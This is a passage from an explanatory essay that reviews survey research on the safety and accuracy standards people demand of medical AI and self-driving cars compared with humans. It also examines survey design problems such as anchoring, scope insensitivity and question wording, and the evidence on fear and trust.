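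More recently, *Var femte svensk kan låta AI ställa diagnosen* (Cavling, 2026) reported that one in five Swedes could let AI make a diagnosis without a doctor. That is hard to reconcile with a demand for zero misses, unless different people hold the two views or those who would accept an AI diagnosis believe AI already misses nothing.

### Specialists compare AI with their best colleagues

Arvidsson and colleagues asked for limits on the AI's mistakes but not on the nurse's. A much smaller Danish poll asked about both humans and machines. The radiology department of Bispebjerg-Frederiksberg Hospital in Copenhagen had introduced an algorithm to diagnose knee osteoarthritis, and it misdiagnosed its first patient. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) report that they then asked the staff, at a morning conference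 in February 2022, how often human readers may make mistakes when reporting on knee osteoarthritis, and how often AI may. The answers averaged 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI, a ratio of 1.7.

Earlier research had found that human readers disagreed with experts on 10% to 14% of these images and that the algorithm was wrong on 13%. The staff would therefore accept roughly the error rate humans already had but reject nearly the same rate from the algorithm.

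The poll is too weak to establish the size of that gap, or even that there was one. Only 45 people answered both questions, and they included secretaries and administrators as well as radiologists and radiographers. Everyone answered about humans first, so the first answer may have influenced the second. The researchers also excluded as an outlier one person who would have accepted errors in 30% of cases from humans and 80% from AI. Without that person, the difference was highly significant (p = 0.002). A rough recalculation from the published averages shows that including the outlier lowers the ratio to 1.4 and raises the p-value to about 0.07, above the conventional limit of 0.05.

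Other surveys have asked specialists to compare AI with their colleagues instead of giving a percentage. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Partridge, Janda and colleagues, 2025) reports 122 replies from Australian dermatologists and trainees in April and May 2024, a response rate of 16%. For AI that helps a dermatologist make a diagnosis, 30% wanted it to match the best dermatologist and another 22% wanted it to be better. 23% would accept average performance or worse. It is strange to hold an assistant to a standard that most dermatologists don't meet themselves.

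The same dermatologists were more lenient about AI that helps non-specialists screen people for melanoma. 38% wanted it to be at least as good as the best dermatologist, and 32% would accept average performance or worse. This may be because a dermatologist can still catch a screening error later, or because the non-specialists would do worse without the tool.

German surgeons made a similar distinction. *The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence* (Pecqueux, Riediger and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 161 of them between April and December 2021. For disease screening, 41% wanted AI to perform at least as well as a specialist with more than 15 years of experience. For treatment decisions, such as whether to operate, 59% wanted this. Both questionnaires drew on the same earlier survey of Australian and New Zealand specialists, so some of the agreement may come from the questions.

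In that earlier survey, conducted in 2019, 63% of dermatologists wanted diagnostic AI to be at least as good as the best dermatologists, compared with 52% in 2024. With samples of 97 and 122 people, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance, and 7% of the 2024 sample skipped the question. The drop is therefore weak evidence that familiarity with AI made dermatologists less demanding.

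### Doctors are strict with themselves too

In February 2018, Harskamp and colleagues surveyed Dutch general practitioners about chest pain, without mentioning AI. Of 1,000 doctors invited, 313 completed the questionnaire. Most (82%) estimated that general practitioners miss an acute coronary syndrome between 0.5% and 5% of the time. But about 70% said they would accept only a 0.1% to 1% risk of missing one in a patient without typical symptoms.

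The most common estimate of the miss rate was 1% to 2.5%, and the most common limit was 0.5% to 1%. Meeting that limit could require anything from no improvement to a fivefold one, a range that includes the 3.2-fold improvement Swedish physicians asked of AI. The comparison is rough because the limit applied only to patients without typical symptoms, who are probably less likely to have a heart problem.

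The Dutch and Swedish percentages also seem to measure different things, since the Swedish ones are shares of emergencies and the Dutch ones appear to be shares of all patients with chest pain. In the earlier example, the nurse misses 16% of emergencies, but those missed cases are only 0.8% of everyone who seeks help, a rate many of the Dutch doctors would accept. So we can't use the Dutch survey to work out how much of the Swedish demand is specific to AI. It does show that doctors ask for better results than they believe their profession achieves, even when no machine is involved.

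The respondents' wishes were also hard to satisfy. Harskamp and colleagues concluded that doctors relying on clinical judgment could get below a 1% miss rate only by referring virtually every patient. Yet three quarters of those surveyed wanted no more than 50 unnecessary referrals for each true case. Referring everyone meets that limit only if the disease is common enough. If 5% of patients have it, there are 19 unnecessary referrals per case. At 1.5%, the low end of the range the researchers cite, there are about 66.

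A limit can also be set without asking doctors what they find acceptable. Harskamp and colleagues cite a proposal to tolerate a 2% miss rate, because below that level further testing would harm patients at least as much as it helped them. By that reasoning, a doctor or an AI that missed no cases could be worse for patients than one that missed a few.

### When respondents have to trade

Accuracy can look far less important in choice experiments, where people must give something up to get more of it. *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* by Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,027 Danes, who each made 12 choices between hypothetical AI systems for hospitals. The systems differed in six features, and respondents could reject all the options.

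| Feature of the AI system | Weight in people's choices |
|---|---|
| whether a physician is responsible for the decision | 46.8% |
| how well someone can explain the decision | 27.3% |
| whether anyone has tested the system for discrimination | 14.8% |
| how well it performs compared with a physician | 6.6% |
| whether it diagnoses or plans treatment | 3.0% |
| how severe the disease is | 1.5% |

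The worst system in the Danish survey was as good as a physician, and the others were "somewhat" or "significantly" better. Replacing an equally good system with a significantly better one raised its estimated appeal by 0.59 points, while making a physician responsible instead of the system raised it by 3.80. This difference doesn't show that Danes hardly care about accuracy, because a feature's weight depends on the distance between its best and worst options. Performance would probably have counted for much more if some of the systems had been worse than a physician, as Ploug and colleagues acknowledge.

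The experiment does show that, once AI is as accurate as a physician, Danes would rather have a physician in charge than have the AI become more accurate. A later experiment in Singapore, *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, adapted the Danish questionnaire in 2023, and responsibility again mattered most to respondents.

Those two experiments are unusual. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 choice experiments on health AI, covering 30 uses. Effectiveness, which includes accuracy, was the most important feature in 17 of the 30. But the options offered also affect this result. In one Chinese experiment, accuracy ranged from 60% to 100% while the time to a diagnosis ranged only from 0 to 30 minutes, which gave accuracy more room to influence people's choices.

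In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026) tested whether patients prefer a human to an AI that makes just as many mistakes. Macular disease damages the center of the retina, and doctors use scans to decide whether a patient needs more treatment. In May and June 2024, 181 readers of a British charity's newsletter, most of them with the disease, ranked 13 ways of reading the scans. The options differed in error rate (5%, 10% or 20%), the wait for a result, whether a human or an AI read the scan first, and whether a human, an AI or nobody checked it.

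The error rate accounted for 34.4% of the weight in patients' rankings, the second check for 33.6%, speed for 21.1%, and whether a human or an AI read the scan first for only 10.9%. On average, patients rated human and AI first readers almost identically. They valued a second check by an AI nearly as much as one by a human, and adding either raised an option's score more than cutting the error rate from 20% to 5% did.

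These patients didn't ask AI to be more accurate than a human. But an average near zero can result from strong preferences in opposite directions, and in the written comments a consistent minority wanted humans to make decisions about humans. The sample was also far from typical. Participants volunteered, 72% knew what AI is, and about half of those who started the survey didn't finish it. Clinton and colleagues cite other research in which patients trusted AI less than a human.

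Patients in both the Danish and the British experiments valued safeguards that accuracy figures don't measure. Americans seem to want them too. The University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* describes an experiment in which US adults were more likely to choose medical AI if it performed better, if a clinician was present, or if the Food and Drug Administration had approved it. Thompson's *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* reported in November 2026 that American patients were more comfortable than doctors with AI in care decisions, as long as human oversight remained. A patient who says that AI must catch 100 of 100 emergencies may therefore be imagining it working alone, and might accept a lower figure if a doctor checked the results.

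## How much of the number comes from the wording of the question?

The same survey answers can support a demand that self-driving cars be four times safer or almost 400 times safer, depending on the baseline the analyst chooses. Wording adds further uncertainty, more about the level of safety people want than about the finding that they expect more of machines than of human drivers. This is because people judging human drivers in the Chinese, Korean and American surveys answered nearly the same questions, with the same faults.

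### Four times safer or 376 times safer

Half of the Chinese respondents in the survey by Liu and colleagues accepted 2.1 deaths per million people a year from human driving and 0.5 from self-driving vehicles, a ratio of about four. But the researchers cite a death rate of 188 per million for Chinese roads, which is 376 times what half the respondents would accept from self-driving vehicles.

| What the analyst compares | China | South Korea |
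|---|---|---|
| accepted risk from human drivers ÷ accepted risk from self-driving vehicles | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| actual road deaths ÷ accepted risk from human drivers | 90 | 8.5 |
| actual road deaths ÷ accepted risk from self-driving vehicles | 376 | 38 |

The Chinese figure of 376 is the product of a roughly 90-fold gap between the risk on real roads and the risk people accept from human drivers, and a roughly fourfold gap between the risks they accept from human drivers and from machines. Only the fourfold gap concerns automation.

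The lines that Liu and colleagues fitted to the answers also imply that about 14% of people in China would accept today's death rate from human drivers, and 8% would accept it from self-driving vehicles. In South Korea, the shares are 24% and 15%. Most respondents would therefore reject the current risk from human driving, although about three quarters held a driving license. Liu and colleagues explain that people tolerate more risk than they call acceptable because they want the benefits of vehicles, but the questionnaire presented the risks without any benefits.

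The answer scale probably also made people look stricter. The researchers counted "hard to accept" as a refusal, but someone can find road deaths hard to accept and still accept them in exchange for having cars. If only "never accept" counted as a refusal, every accepted risk would be higher. The ratio between the accepted risks for human-driven and self-driving vehicles might rise or fall. The data are public, so someone could check.

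The researchers also discarded 51 of 600 Korean questionnaires and 35 of 534 Chinese ones for abnormal patterns, such as identical answers to most questions. Discarding them is sensible if people were ticking boxes without reading, but a person who believes that no road death is ever acceptable would also give identical answers.

The two groups differed in more than who was driving. One judged familiar traffic, while the other judged an imagined future after reading a description of it. In the later taxi experiments, the description said that the car had no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody could intervene, and that passengers could sleep or watch a film. People who judged the human taxi driver read nothing comparable. These descriptions may explain some of the difference between the groups' answers.

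Liu and colleagues combine both kinds of multiple in one proposed scheme. Under it, self-driving vehicles no safer than human drivers would be unacceptable, vehicles four to five times as safe would be tolerable, and vehicles dozens to hundreds of times safer than current traffic would be broadly acceptable. The scheme switches baselines, because the "four to five" is relative to the risk people accept from human drivers and the "dozens to hundreds" is relative to the risk human drivers actually pose. The researchers say they don't intend it for immediate use by regulators.

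### Buying, riding and "100% safe"

The American questions have different problems. In their second survey, Shariff and colleagues asked how much safer than the average human a self-driving car must be "before you would choose to buy one", but the line on which people answered began "I would ride with a self-driving car". Buying a car means spending a lot of money and relying on it every day, while a ride may last ten minutes. Someone could reasonably want a car to be much safer before buying it than before riding in it.

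As described earlier, that survey also explained safety as a cut in the risk of death and then collected answers as percentiles. The label at the top of the scale added another meaning. The scale ran through 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% to "Only if it were 100% safe". The top of a percentile scale should mean a car that drives more safely than everyone in the country, but such a car could still crash, while a 100% safe car never would. Respondents who wanted a car as good as the best human driver had to choose either "100% safe" or a lower level than they wanted. When they rated their own driving, the top of the scale was labeled only "100%".

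The opening question about self-driving cars involved buying one, so the people who judged human taxi drivers must have answered a different question. (The article prints only the version about self-driving cars.) Part of the gap between humans and machines in that survey may therefore come from the difference between buying a car and hiring a driver. But this can't explain the whole gap, because there was still a difference of 11 percentile points in the 2018 follow-up, which was only about rides.

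Respondents using the slider in the team's first survey could not choose a car less safe than the average driver, so every careless answer counted as a demand for a safer car. If everyone had placed the slider at random, the average answer would have been a car with half as many crashes, and about 11% of people would have chosen a value between 0 and 10, the same share as said they would ride in a car 10% safer than average.

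The respondents weren't all guessing, since their answers varied with their age and with how safely they thought they drove. But we can't tell from the 11% alone whether people were cautious or had no clear opinion. Even the link with how they rated their own driving is hard to interpret, because they gave that rating on the same kind of slider, and some may have set both sliders to the same place.

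Small changes in wording can matter even when a question has no obvious fault. *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) gives the example that fewer people agree to "forbid" an action than to "not allow" it, although the two mean the same thing. It also notes that almost a quarter of people choose "don't know" on most attitude questions if the survey offers it, but choose another answer if it doesn't. The Chinese and Korean questionnaires offered four degrees of acceptance and no "don't know" option.

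### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. In the classic 1974 demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 percent when it stopped at 65.

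Safety surveys contain many possible anchors. Shariff and colleagues used 10%, 50% and 100% as examples in their first question and labeled the slider at 0, 50 and 100. Liu and colleagues gave people road casualty figures and then a fixed list of risks to rate.

In Korea, the answers about human drivers fell suspiciously close to the middle of that list. Counting in factors of ten, the midpoint of the listed risks of death was one in 100,000, and half of the Korean respondents accepted almost exactly that risk. The listed risks of injury were ten times higher, with a midpoint of one in 10,000, and half of the respondents accepted about one in 11,600.

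This pattern would appear if people had no firm opinion and spread their answers evenly across the list, or if they minded a death about nine times as much as an injury. The Chinese answers were further from the middle, which is some evidence that the list did not determine everything. Researchers could test the list's effect by giving another random group a list of risks ten times smaller and seeing whether the accepted risk falls too.

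If an anchor affects both groups, the comparison between human and machine may be more reliable than the absolute levels. Arrow and colleagues report a similar pattern in market research, where surveys estimate relative demand better than absolute demand. By that reasoning, we should trust "people want self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers" more than "people accept 0.5 deaths per million". The ratio of four to five falls in between, because it is relative but depends on the exact shape of both curves.

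Asking people to say yes or no to a given number doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone still has to choose which numbers to offer and to whom. *Referendum contingent valuation estimates*, a paper on surveys of this type, shows that even chance differences in which respondents are offered which amounts can affect the result.

### Scope insensitivity and very small risks

Scope insensitivity means giving nearly the same answer when the amount at stake changes greatly. The best-known example is a study in which William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to keep migratory birds from dying in ponds filled with oil. Arrow and colleagues report that, on average, people would pay as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 20,000 or 200,000.

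Respondents to the Chinese and Korean driving surveys reacted to the size of the risk, but only weakly. When the risk of death fell by a factor of ten, acceptance in China rose by about 18 percentage points for human drivers and 17 for self-driving vehicles. In South Korea, it rose by 28 and 22 points.

These surveys were also an easy test of whether people respond to the size of a risk, because each person rated eight sizes of the same risk and could see that the smaller ones ought to be more acceptable. Arrow and colleagues rejected this design for environmental surveys because it can force people to be consistent without making their answers realistic. In the Korean taxi experiments, different people judged different levels of safety, and making the self-driving taxi five times as safe raised willingness to ride by only about one point on a ten-point scale.

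This weak response to changes in risk raises the "four to five times" figure. If the Korean respondents had reacted twice as strongly, the same 15-point gap in acceptance would have given a ratio of about 2 instead of 4.6. The 4.6 therefore reflects both how much people distrust machines and how little they respond to small probabilities.

In *Contingent Valuation*, Carson (2012) defends stated-preference surveys but concedes that respondents often understand low-probability risks poorly, as consumers do when they choose insurance. He says pictures of the risk can help, citing a 2001 study by Corso, Hammitt and Graham.

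The way a survey presents a small risk can also make an improvement look trivial or important. In an example from Shariff and colleagues, a 10% improvement moves the lifetime risk of death only from 1 in 600 to 1 in 660, which sounds trivial, but it would save about 3,700 lives a year across the United States. The DG Cities survey, in which a 10% cut nearly doubled support, also described the cut for the whole country. The two surveys asked about different decisions in different countries, so the contrast is only suggestive, but researchers could test both descriptions on the same population.

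### One option at a time, or two side by side

People can reverse their preferences when they see two options together instead of one at a time. In a 1996 study, the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a used music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the bigger one, $27 against $19. When people saw only one, those shown the undamaged dictionary offered $24, and those shown the torn one offered $20. Anyone can see that a cover is torn, but it is hard to judge whether 10,000 entries is a lot without another dictionary to compare.

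A crash rate is hard to judge on its own, like the number of entries in a dictionary, but an empty driver's seat is as easy to notice as a torn cover. In the surveys by Liu and by Shariff, each person judged only human drivers or only self-driving cars. They may have given the missing driver more weight than they would have if they had seen both safety records together, but neither team tested this.

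Asking people about both humans and AI doesn't necessarily remove the gap. The Danish radiology staff answered both questions and still allowed AI fewer errors on average. Asking both can also suggest to people that their answers ought to differ.

Which method is better depends on what the survey is for. A regulator deciding whether to license robotaxis can compare their record with that of human drivers, so a survey meant to advise that regulator should probably show respondents both records. Someone who reads about a robotaxi killing a pedestrian sees no such comparison, so a survey meant to predict public anger should perhaps leave it out.

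### Demands that cost nothing

Moving a safety slider from 50 to 90 doesn't raise the fare or make anyone wait longer for the service. Arrow and colleagues warned that when a survey asks people to name any amount they like, those who take the question seriously are more likely to notice that a large answer is "a costless way to make a point".

Arrow and colleagues describe someone who offers $100 to reduce the risk of an oil spill but might offer less if asked which other spending to give up. They also point out that individually plausible answers can add up to an impossible total. For example, a household might offer $50 to prevent one kind of environmental damage, but if it offered $50 for every kind, the total could exceed its income.

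The Swedish respondents who demanded medical AI that misses no emergencies also didn't have to give up anything in return, so we can learn very little from their answers about how much delay, money or human oversight people would trade for that result. Danes who had to trade features against each other cared much less about extra accuracy, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show that the trade-offs were the reason.

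Respondents may also have reasons to exaggerate. If they think a government will act on the survey, people who dislike self-driving cars can ask for near perfection to keep them off the road, and enthusiasts can name a low number to speed them up. If they think nobody will act on it, they have little reason to consider their answer carefully. (Whether people later do what they said they would is a separate problem, hypothetical bias.)

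### The dispute over contingent valuation

Economists have argued about these problems for decades, mainly in debates over contingent valuation, which asks people to put a price on public goods such as clean rivers. The argument became heated after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989. According to Carson, a survey that he and his colleagues conducted for the state found that the American public would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. Another estimate put the direct losses from missed recreation at only $4 million. The survey figure was so much larger because it included people who cared about the place but might never visit it.

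Exxon settled for about $3 billion. It had also sponsored research that concluded contingent valuation was unreliable. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) then asked a panel chaired by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether courts could use such surveys.

The panel concluded that surveys could be the "starting point" for assessing damages if they met strict conditions. It said researchers should draw random samples, preferably interview people in person, ask them to vote for or against a program at a stated price, and remind them what else they could do with the money. The panel put the burden of proof on the survey's designers. It would call the findings unreliable if many people refused to answer, or if respondents didn't understand the task, didn't believe the scenario, couldn't explain their votes, or gave answers that varied too little with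 the amount of damage.

Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation*, argued that surveys should pass an adding-up test. Suppose people would pay $30 to protect one lake and, after paying that, another $20 to protect a second. A different group asked about both lakes together should then offer $50. Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed such tests. They argued that respondents had no real preferences to measure, a problem that better questionnaires couldn't fix. Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, was harsher, writing that respondents were "essentially inventing their answers on the fly" and that the surveys should have "zero weight" in public decisions until researchers solved these problems.

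Carson replied that the bird study was badly designed. It also told people what share of the bird population was at risk, and the three groups read "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%". Those shares sound similar, so it made sense to offer to pay similar amounts. When Michael Hanemann repeated the study with 1% and 10% of the population at risk, the answers differed substantially. Carson had also found 30 tests in which separate groups gave different answers for different amounts of a good. In two large surveys, on pollution off Los Angeles and on an Australian conservation zone, people said they would pay almost twice as much for the larger program.

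Carson pointed out that students had failed the adding-up test with coffee and pizza. If people are inconsistent about things they buy all the time, inconsistency doesn't prove that they have no preferences about lakes. But it does make their answers a poor basis for precise calculations about any good.

Both sides had interests in the outcome. Carson discloses that he led the economic work on the government's damage assessment for the Exxon Valdez spill. Several leading critics, including Diamond and Hausman, had testified to the NOAA panel on behalf of oil and chemical companies, according to *Contingent Valuation Surveys*.

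Carson's evidence shows that scope insensitivity isn't inevitable. It gives less support to safety multiples, because most scope tests check only whether people offer more for a larger good. To calculate that a car must be four times safer, rather than two or eight, we need to know how much people's answers change and whether the size of that change is meaningful. Safety thresholds also involve low-probability risks, which Carson admits people often misunderstand.

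Diamond and Hausman's suspicion that people have no settled preferences is especially plausible for a technology respondents have never used. The Koreans who had never heard of self-driving vehicles can hardly have had an acceptable death rate in mind before the survey. But they could still have had a real preference for human drivers, since that is a much simpler preference.

These methods are still in use despite the dispute. *From Hopeless to Curious?* (2013), a reply to Hausman, argued that the debate was still open and that dismissing contingent valuation was unwarranted. According to the OECD, the number of studies has grown substantially since the 1990s. Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead (2026), in *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research*, note that environmental policy analysts still often use stated preferences, now commonly through choice experiments.

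### What better design can fix

*Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2016) is probably the most widely used successor to the NOAA rules. A stated-preference guide from the European research project MARBEFES (2026) still relies on it. The 2016 guidance covers health and the environment, but much of it also applies to self-driving cars.

Johnston and colleagues recommend at least four to six focus groups for most surveys, followed by a pilot study where possible. Such testing could have caught the clearest faults in the American questions, which researchers can fix by asking about buying and riding separately, using one scale throughout, allowing answers below average, and labeling the top of the scale correctly. They also advise against vague terms such as "high" and "low" unless the survey defines them. By that standard, the British survey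 should define "much safer" with a number.

Other faults are harder to remove, but researchers can measure them by randomly varying the question order, the range of risks and the examples, then reporting how much the answers change. Johnston and colleagues mention short tutorials, risk ladders and grids of squares as aids that have worked for small probabilities. A survey could show a town of 100,000 people and mark the number who would die on its roads each year under each option.

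Respondents also have to believe what the survey tells them. In the Korean taxi experiment, Liu and colleagues told people that the human driver and the self-driving taxi were equally safe, yet people rated their trust in the driving at 6.2 for the human and 5.1 for the machine. Some may have doubted the claim. If so, their doubt explains part of the extra safety they wanted. Asking respondents whether they believed the stated facts would help separate this doubt from a dislike of being driven by a machine.

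A survey could ask people to vote instead of giving them a slider on which asking for more safety has no downside. For example, a city might ask residents to choose between licensing robotaxis next year that have half as many serious crashes as human drivers and waiting three more years for a version that has one fifth as many. Other random groups would see different crash rates and delays, so researchers could estimate how support changes with safety and how much delay people would accept. Nobody would have to make up a figure for how many times safer than human drivers the cars should be. Johnston and colleagues stress that people should believe their answers might affect the decision and that they would have to bear the cost. The city would therefore need to tell residents, truthfully, that it would take the result into account.

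The wording would affect the answer to any such survey. Arrow and colleagues thought that framing and question order affected all surveys of attitudes, and that no mechanical correction was possible. We therefore can't correct "four to five times" by dividing it by a standard allowance for exaggeration. Better wording also can't settle whether a government should compare self-driving cars with the roads people have or with the much safer roads they say they would accept. In the Chinese data, that choice alone changes the multiple by a factor of 90.

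## Why do people ask more of machines than of people?

The best available evidence, from experiments in China and South Korea, suggests that people distrust a self-driving car even when told it is as safe as a human driver, and that the idea of riding in one frightens them. Overconfidence about their own driving may raise the standard they set for any driver, but it doesn't seem to explain why they set a higher one for machines. Researchers have tested some other popular explanations, such as the fear of betrayal, mostly on products like vaccines and air bags.

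### Starr's thousandfold gap

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr tried to infer from accident statistics, rather than by asking people, which risks they accept. He reasoned that the statistics should reflect what people accept because societies find an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its dangers through trial, error and correction. He estimated the benefits and the risk of death for a range of activities and concluded that people accept "voluntary" risks about 1,000 times greater than "involuntary" ones.

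The figure of 1,000 is the approximate distance between two lines on a graph, and the line for involuntary risks had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural disasters. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural disasters, so that point's position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. When Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalyzed the data without it in *Revealed Preferences*, the involuntary line became far steeper than the voluntary one, and the two lines crossed. No single multiple could then describe the gap, because its size depended on where it was measured. The ratios that Liu and colleagues calculated for self-driving cars vary for a similar reason, although their lines are much closer to parallel.

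Individual points were also easy to move. Starr put the yearly benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person, based on how much the economy might shrink without it. Otway and Cohen used the output of the utility industry instead and got about $100. They didn't claim either number was correct, only that different assumptions could move the points a long way.

Their more basic objection was that accident records show how many people died but not how dangerous people think an activity is, which is what they base their decisions on. Growing use of a technology also doesn't prove that people approve of its risks. While car travel in the United States rose about sevenfold, real disposable income rose about fourfold, so many people may have started driving because they could finally afford a car.

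Otway and Cohen still thought that choice and personal control play an important part in which risks people accept. This could explain why pedestrians, who never agreed to share the road with robotaxis, would want a higher safety standard for them than passengers would. But it can't explain why passengers want a driverless taxi to be safer than one with a driver, because they freely choose either ride.

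### Asking people about 30 dangers

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues put the question directly to members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study in August 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online, using almost the same wording (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016).

Respondents rated 30 activities and technologies, including smoking, surgery and nuclear power. For each one, they said whether it could be riskier, was acceptable as it was, or was too risky. Those who chose "too risky" then wrote how many times safer it would have to be. The instructions defined an acceptable risk as one where further safety wasn't worth its cost. Unlike the American slider questions about self-driving cars, this definition reminded people that safety has a cost.

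| Judgment | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| too risky | 50% | 26% |
| acceptable | 40% | 66% |
| could be riskier | 10% | 8% |

People had become more content with the same 30 activities, perhaps because many of the risks had fallen, but they were still unhappy about driving. In 2013, respondents who had first rated the benefits of each activity wanted motor vehicles to be 4.7 times safer, and those who had first rated the risks wanted them to be 7.9 times safer. These multiples for cars driven by people are as large as the "four to five times" for self-driving cars.

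Some of the other multiples from 2013 are hard to believe. Respondents rated handguns the riskiest item but found their risk roughly acceptable, while they wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer. In 1978, the riskier an activity seemed, the more people wanted its risk reduced, but this relationship had disappeared by 2013. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest this may be partly because people now think scientists understand all 30 risks well. The relationship would also have disappeared if someone had accidentally matched the multiples to the wrong activities, so it would be unwise to rely on any single multiple, including those for driving, until somebody has checked the data.

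### Dread and the unknown

Fischhoff's respondents also rated each activity on nine characteristics, such as how new its risks were and whether people took them voluntarily. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers could summarize them with two factors. In later work, including a 1987 paper, the psychologist Paul Slovic called these factors dread risk and unknown risk. Dread is highest when risks seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, when people fear them on a gut level, and when their harms and benefits fall on different people. Unknown risks are new, hard to observe and slow to cause harm, and neither scientists nor the people exposed understand them well.

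The same two factors appeared in 2013, and people ranked the 30 activities by risk in much the same order as before. Dread accounted for 37% of the variation in the ratings, up from 21%. It now included how uncontrollable and involuntary a risk seemed, which had contributed little to it in the original study. Nuclear power was still the most dreaded technology on the list, but people no longer considered it especially unknown.

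Neither study asked about AI or self-driving cars. Liu and colleagues argue from this research that people want self-driving cars to be safer than human driving because the cars seem new and less controllable. That is plausible, but the 2013 data don't show that dread makes people demand more safety. Respondents rated activities that scored higher on dread as riskier, but dread did not significantly predict how much risk they would accept. Commercial aviation ranked second on dread, and passengers have little control over a plane, yet respondents on average said flying could be somewhat riskier than it was.

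The researchers used the 2013 multiples to calculate acceptable risk, so if those multiples are wrong, this evidence against dread as an explanation is wrong too. The analysis also compared average ratings for 30 activities, so it can't show whether a person who dreads something more will ask for more safety. To find that out, researchers need to measure dread and acceptance in the same people.

### Fear and trust at equal safety

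Liu's team did this in two experiments. In the first, 292 students at a Chinese university rated their fear, their trust in the driving, and how acceptable the trip's risks were. The second was the Korean taxi experiment described earlier, which used nearly the same questions but also had participants rate their willingness to ride.

People feared the self-driving car much more than the human driver, with average ratings of 6.3 and 4.0 in China and 6.4 and 3.5 in Korea. They trusted the self-driving car only about one point less in both countries. Even so, Liu and colleagues concluded that lower trust, rather than greater fear, explained why people found the risks less acceptable.

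They reached this conclusion through mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. For example, the self-driving taxi raised fear among the Koreans by about 3 points. Among people who judged the same kind of taxi and trusted it equally, willingness to ride was about 0.4 points lower for each extra point of fear. Multiplying the two gives a drop in willingness of about 1.2 points through fear.

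| What people rated | Total effect of self-driving | Through fear | Through trust | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acceptance of the risks, China | −0.73 | +0.23 | −0.48 | −0.49 |
| acceptance of the risks, Korea | −0.56 | −0.09 | −0.22 | −0.25 |
| willingness to ride, Korea | −1.48 | −1.19 | −0.39 | +0.10 |

Fear accounts for most of the drop in willingness to ride. It matters much less for risk acceptance, possibly because people can judge a risk acceptable and still not want to spend the journey afraid.

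Trust explains less of the drop in risk acceptance than the researchers' summary suggests. In both countries, the unexplained part is about as large as the part that trust explains. Liu and colleagues point out that the unexplained part isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show it is zero. In China, its 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 1.07 points to a rise of 0.08.

Mediation analysis can't prove that low trust caused people to reject the risk. The researchers randomly assigned which taxi each person read about, so we know the type of taxi affected people's answers. But they didn't randomly vary trust or fear. A student who had already decided the ride was unacceptable might have reported low trust to be consistent, and a student who dislikes new technology might have given low ratings to everything. In either case, the analysis would give much the same result as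 if low trust had caused the rejection.

The meaning of "trust" is also unclear here, since a low rating may just reflect doubt about the stated safety record. A better experiment would change trust separately, for example by telling a random half of the respondents that an independent laboratory had confirmed the car's safety record. If they then accepted more risk, that would be much stronger evidence that trust matters.

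The later survey about a taxi five times as safe suggests that it is easier to gain people's trust than to reduce their fear. Trust averaged 6.0 for that taxi, almost the same as the 6.1 for the human driver, but fear was still much higher, at 5.4 compared with 3.5. If fear affects willingness to ride as strongly as the Korean estimates imply, the remaining fear should have lowered willingness by about 0.7 points. The observed difference was about 0.5 points, close to that prediction but very uncertain.

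### Thinking you drive better than most

In the second American survey by Shariff and colleagues, the median respondent claimed to drive more safely than 76% of the country's drivers. If people rated themselves accurately, the median would be 50%. In both of the team's national surveys, people who rated their own driving more highly wanted self-driving cars to be safer. This seemed to imply that people would accept a less safe machine if they had a more realistic view of their own driving.

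In an online experiment in May 2018, researchers tested whether people would require less safety of self-driving cars after learning about the better-than-average effect. Half of the 1,925 participants first read about the effect, with examples involving looks, teaching and driving. They rated their own driving at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the other participants. They also required less safety of human taxi drivers. The researchers had predicted the same result for self-driving cars, but they found no detectable difference in the safety participants required of them.

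The published test statistics imply that the explanation shifted the bar for human drivers by about half a standard deviation and the bar for self-driving cars by about a tenth. A small effect on the bar for self-driving cars is still possible, but a drop as large as the one for human drivers is very unlikely. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant.

This result suggests that people don't decide how safe a machine should be by comparing it with their own driving, or at least not only that way. The link in the earlier surveys may have come partly from people using both sliders in the same way. Reading about overconfident drivers may instead have made participants expect less of human drivers in general, which gave them no reason to expect less of a machine. Or the short explanation may have changed the number people gave for their own driving without changing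 what they believed.

Overconfidence in their own driving can help explain why people demand so much of both human drivers and machines, but it doesn't obviously explain why they demand more of machines. Someone who believes they are safer than three quarters of drivers has as much reason to reject an average taxi driver as an average self-driving taxi.

### Losing control

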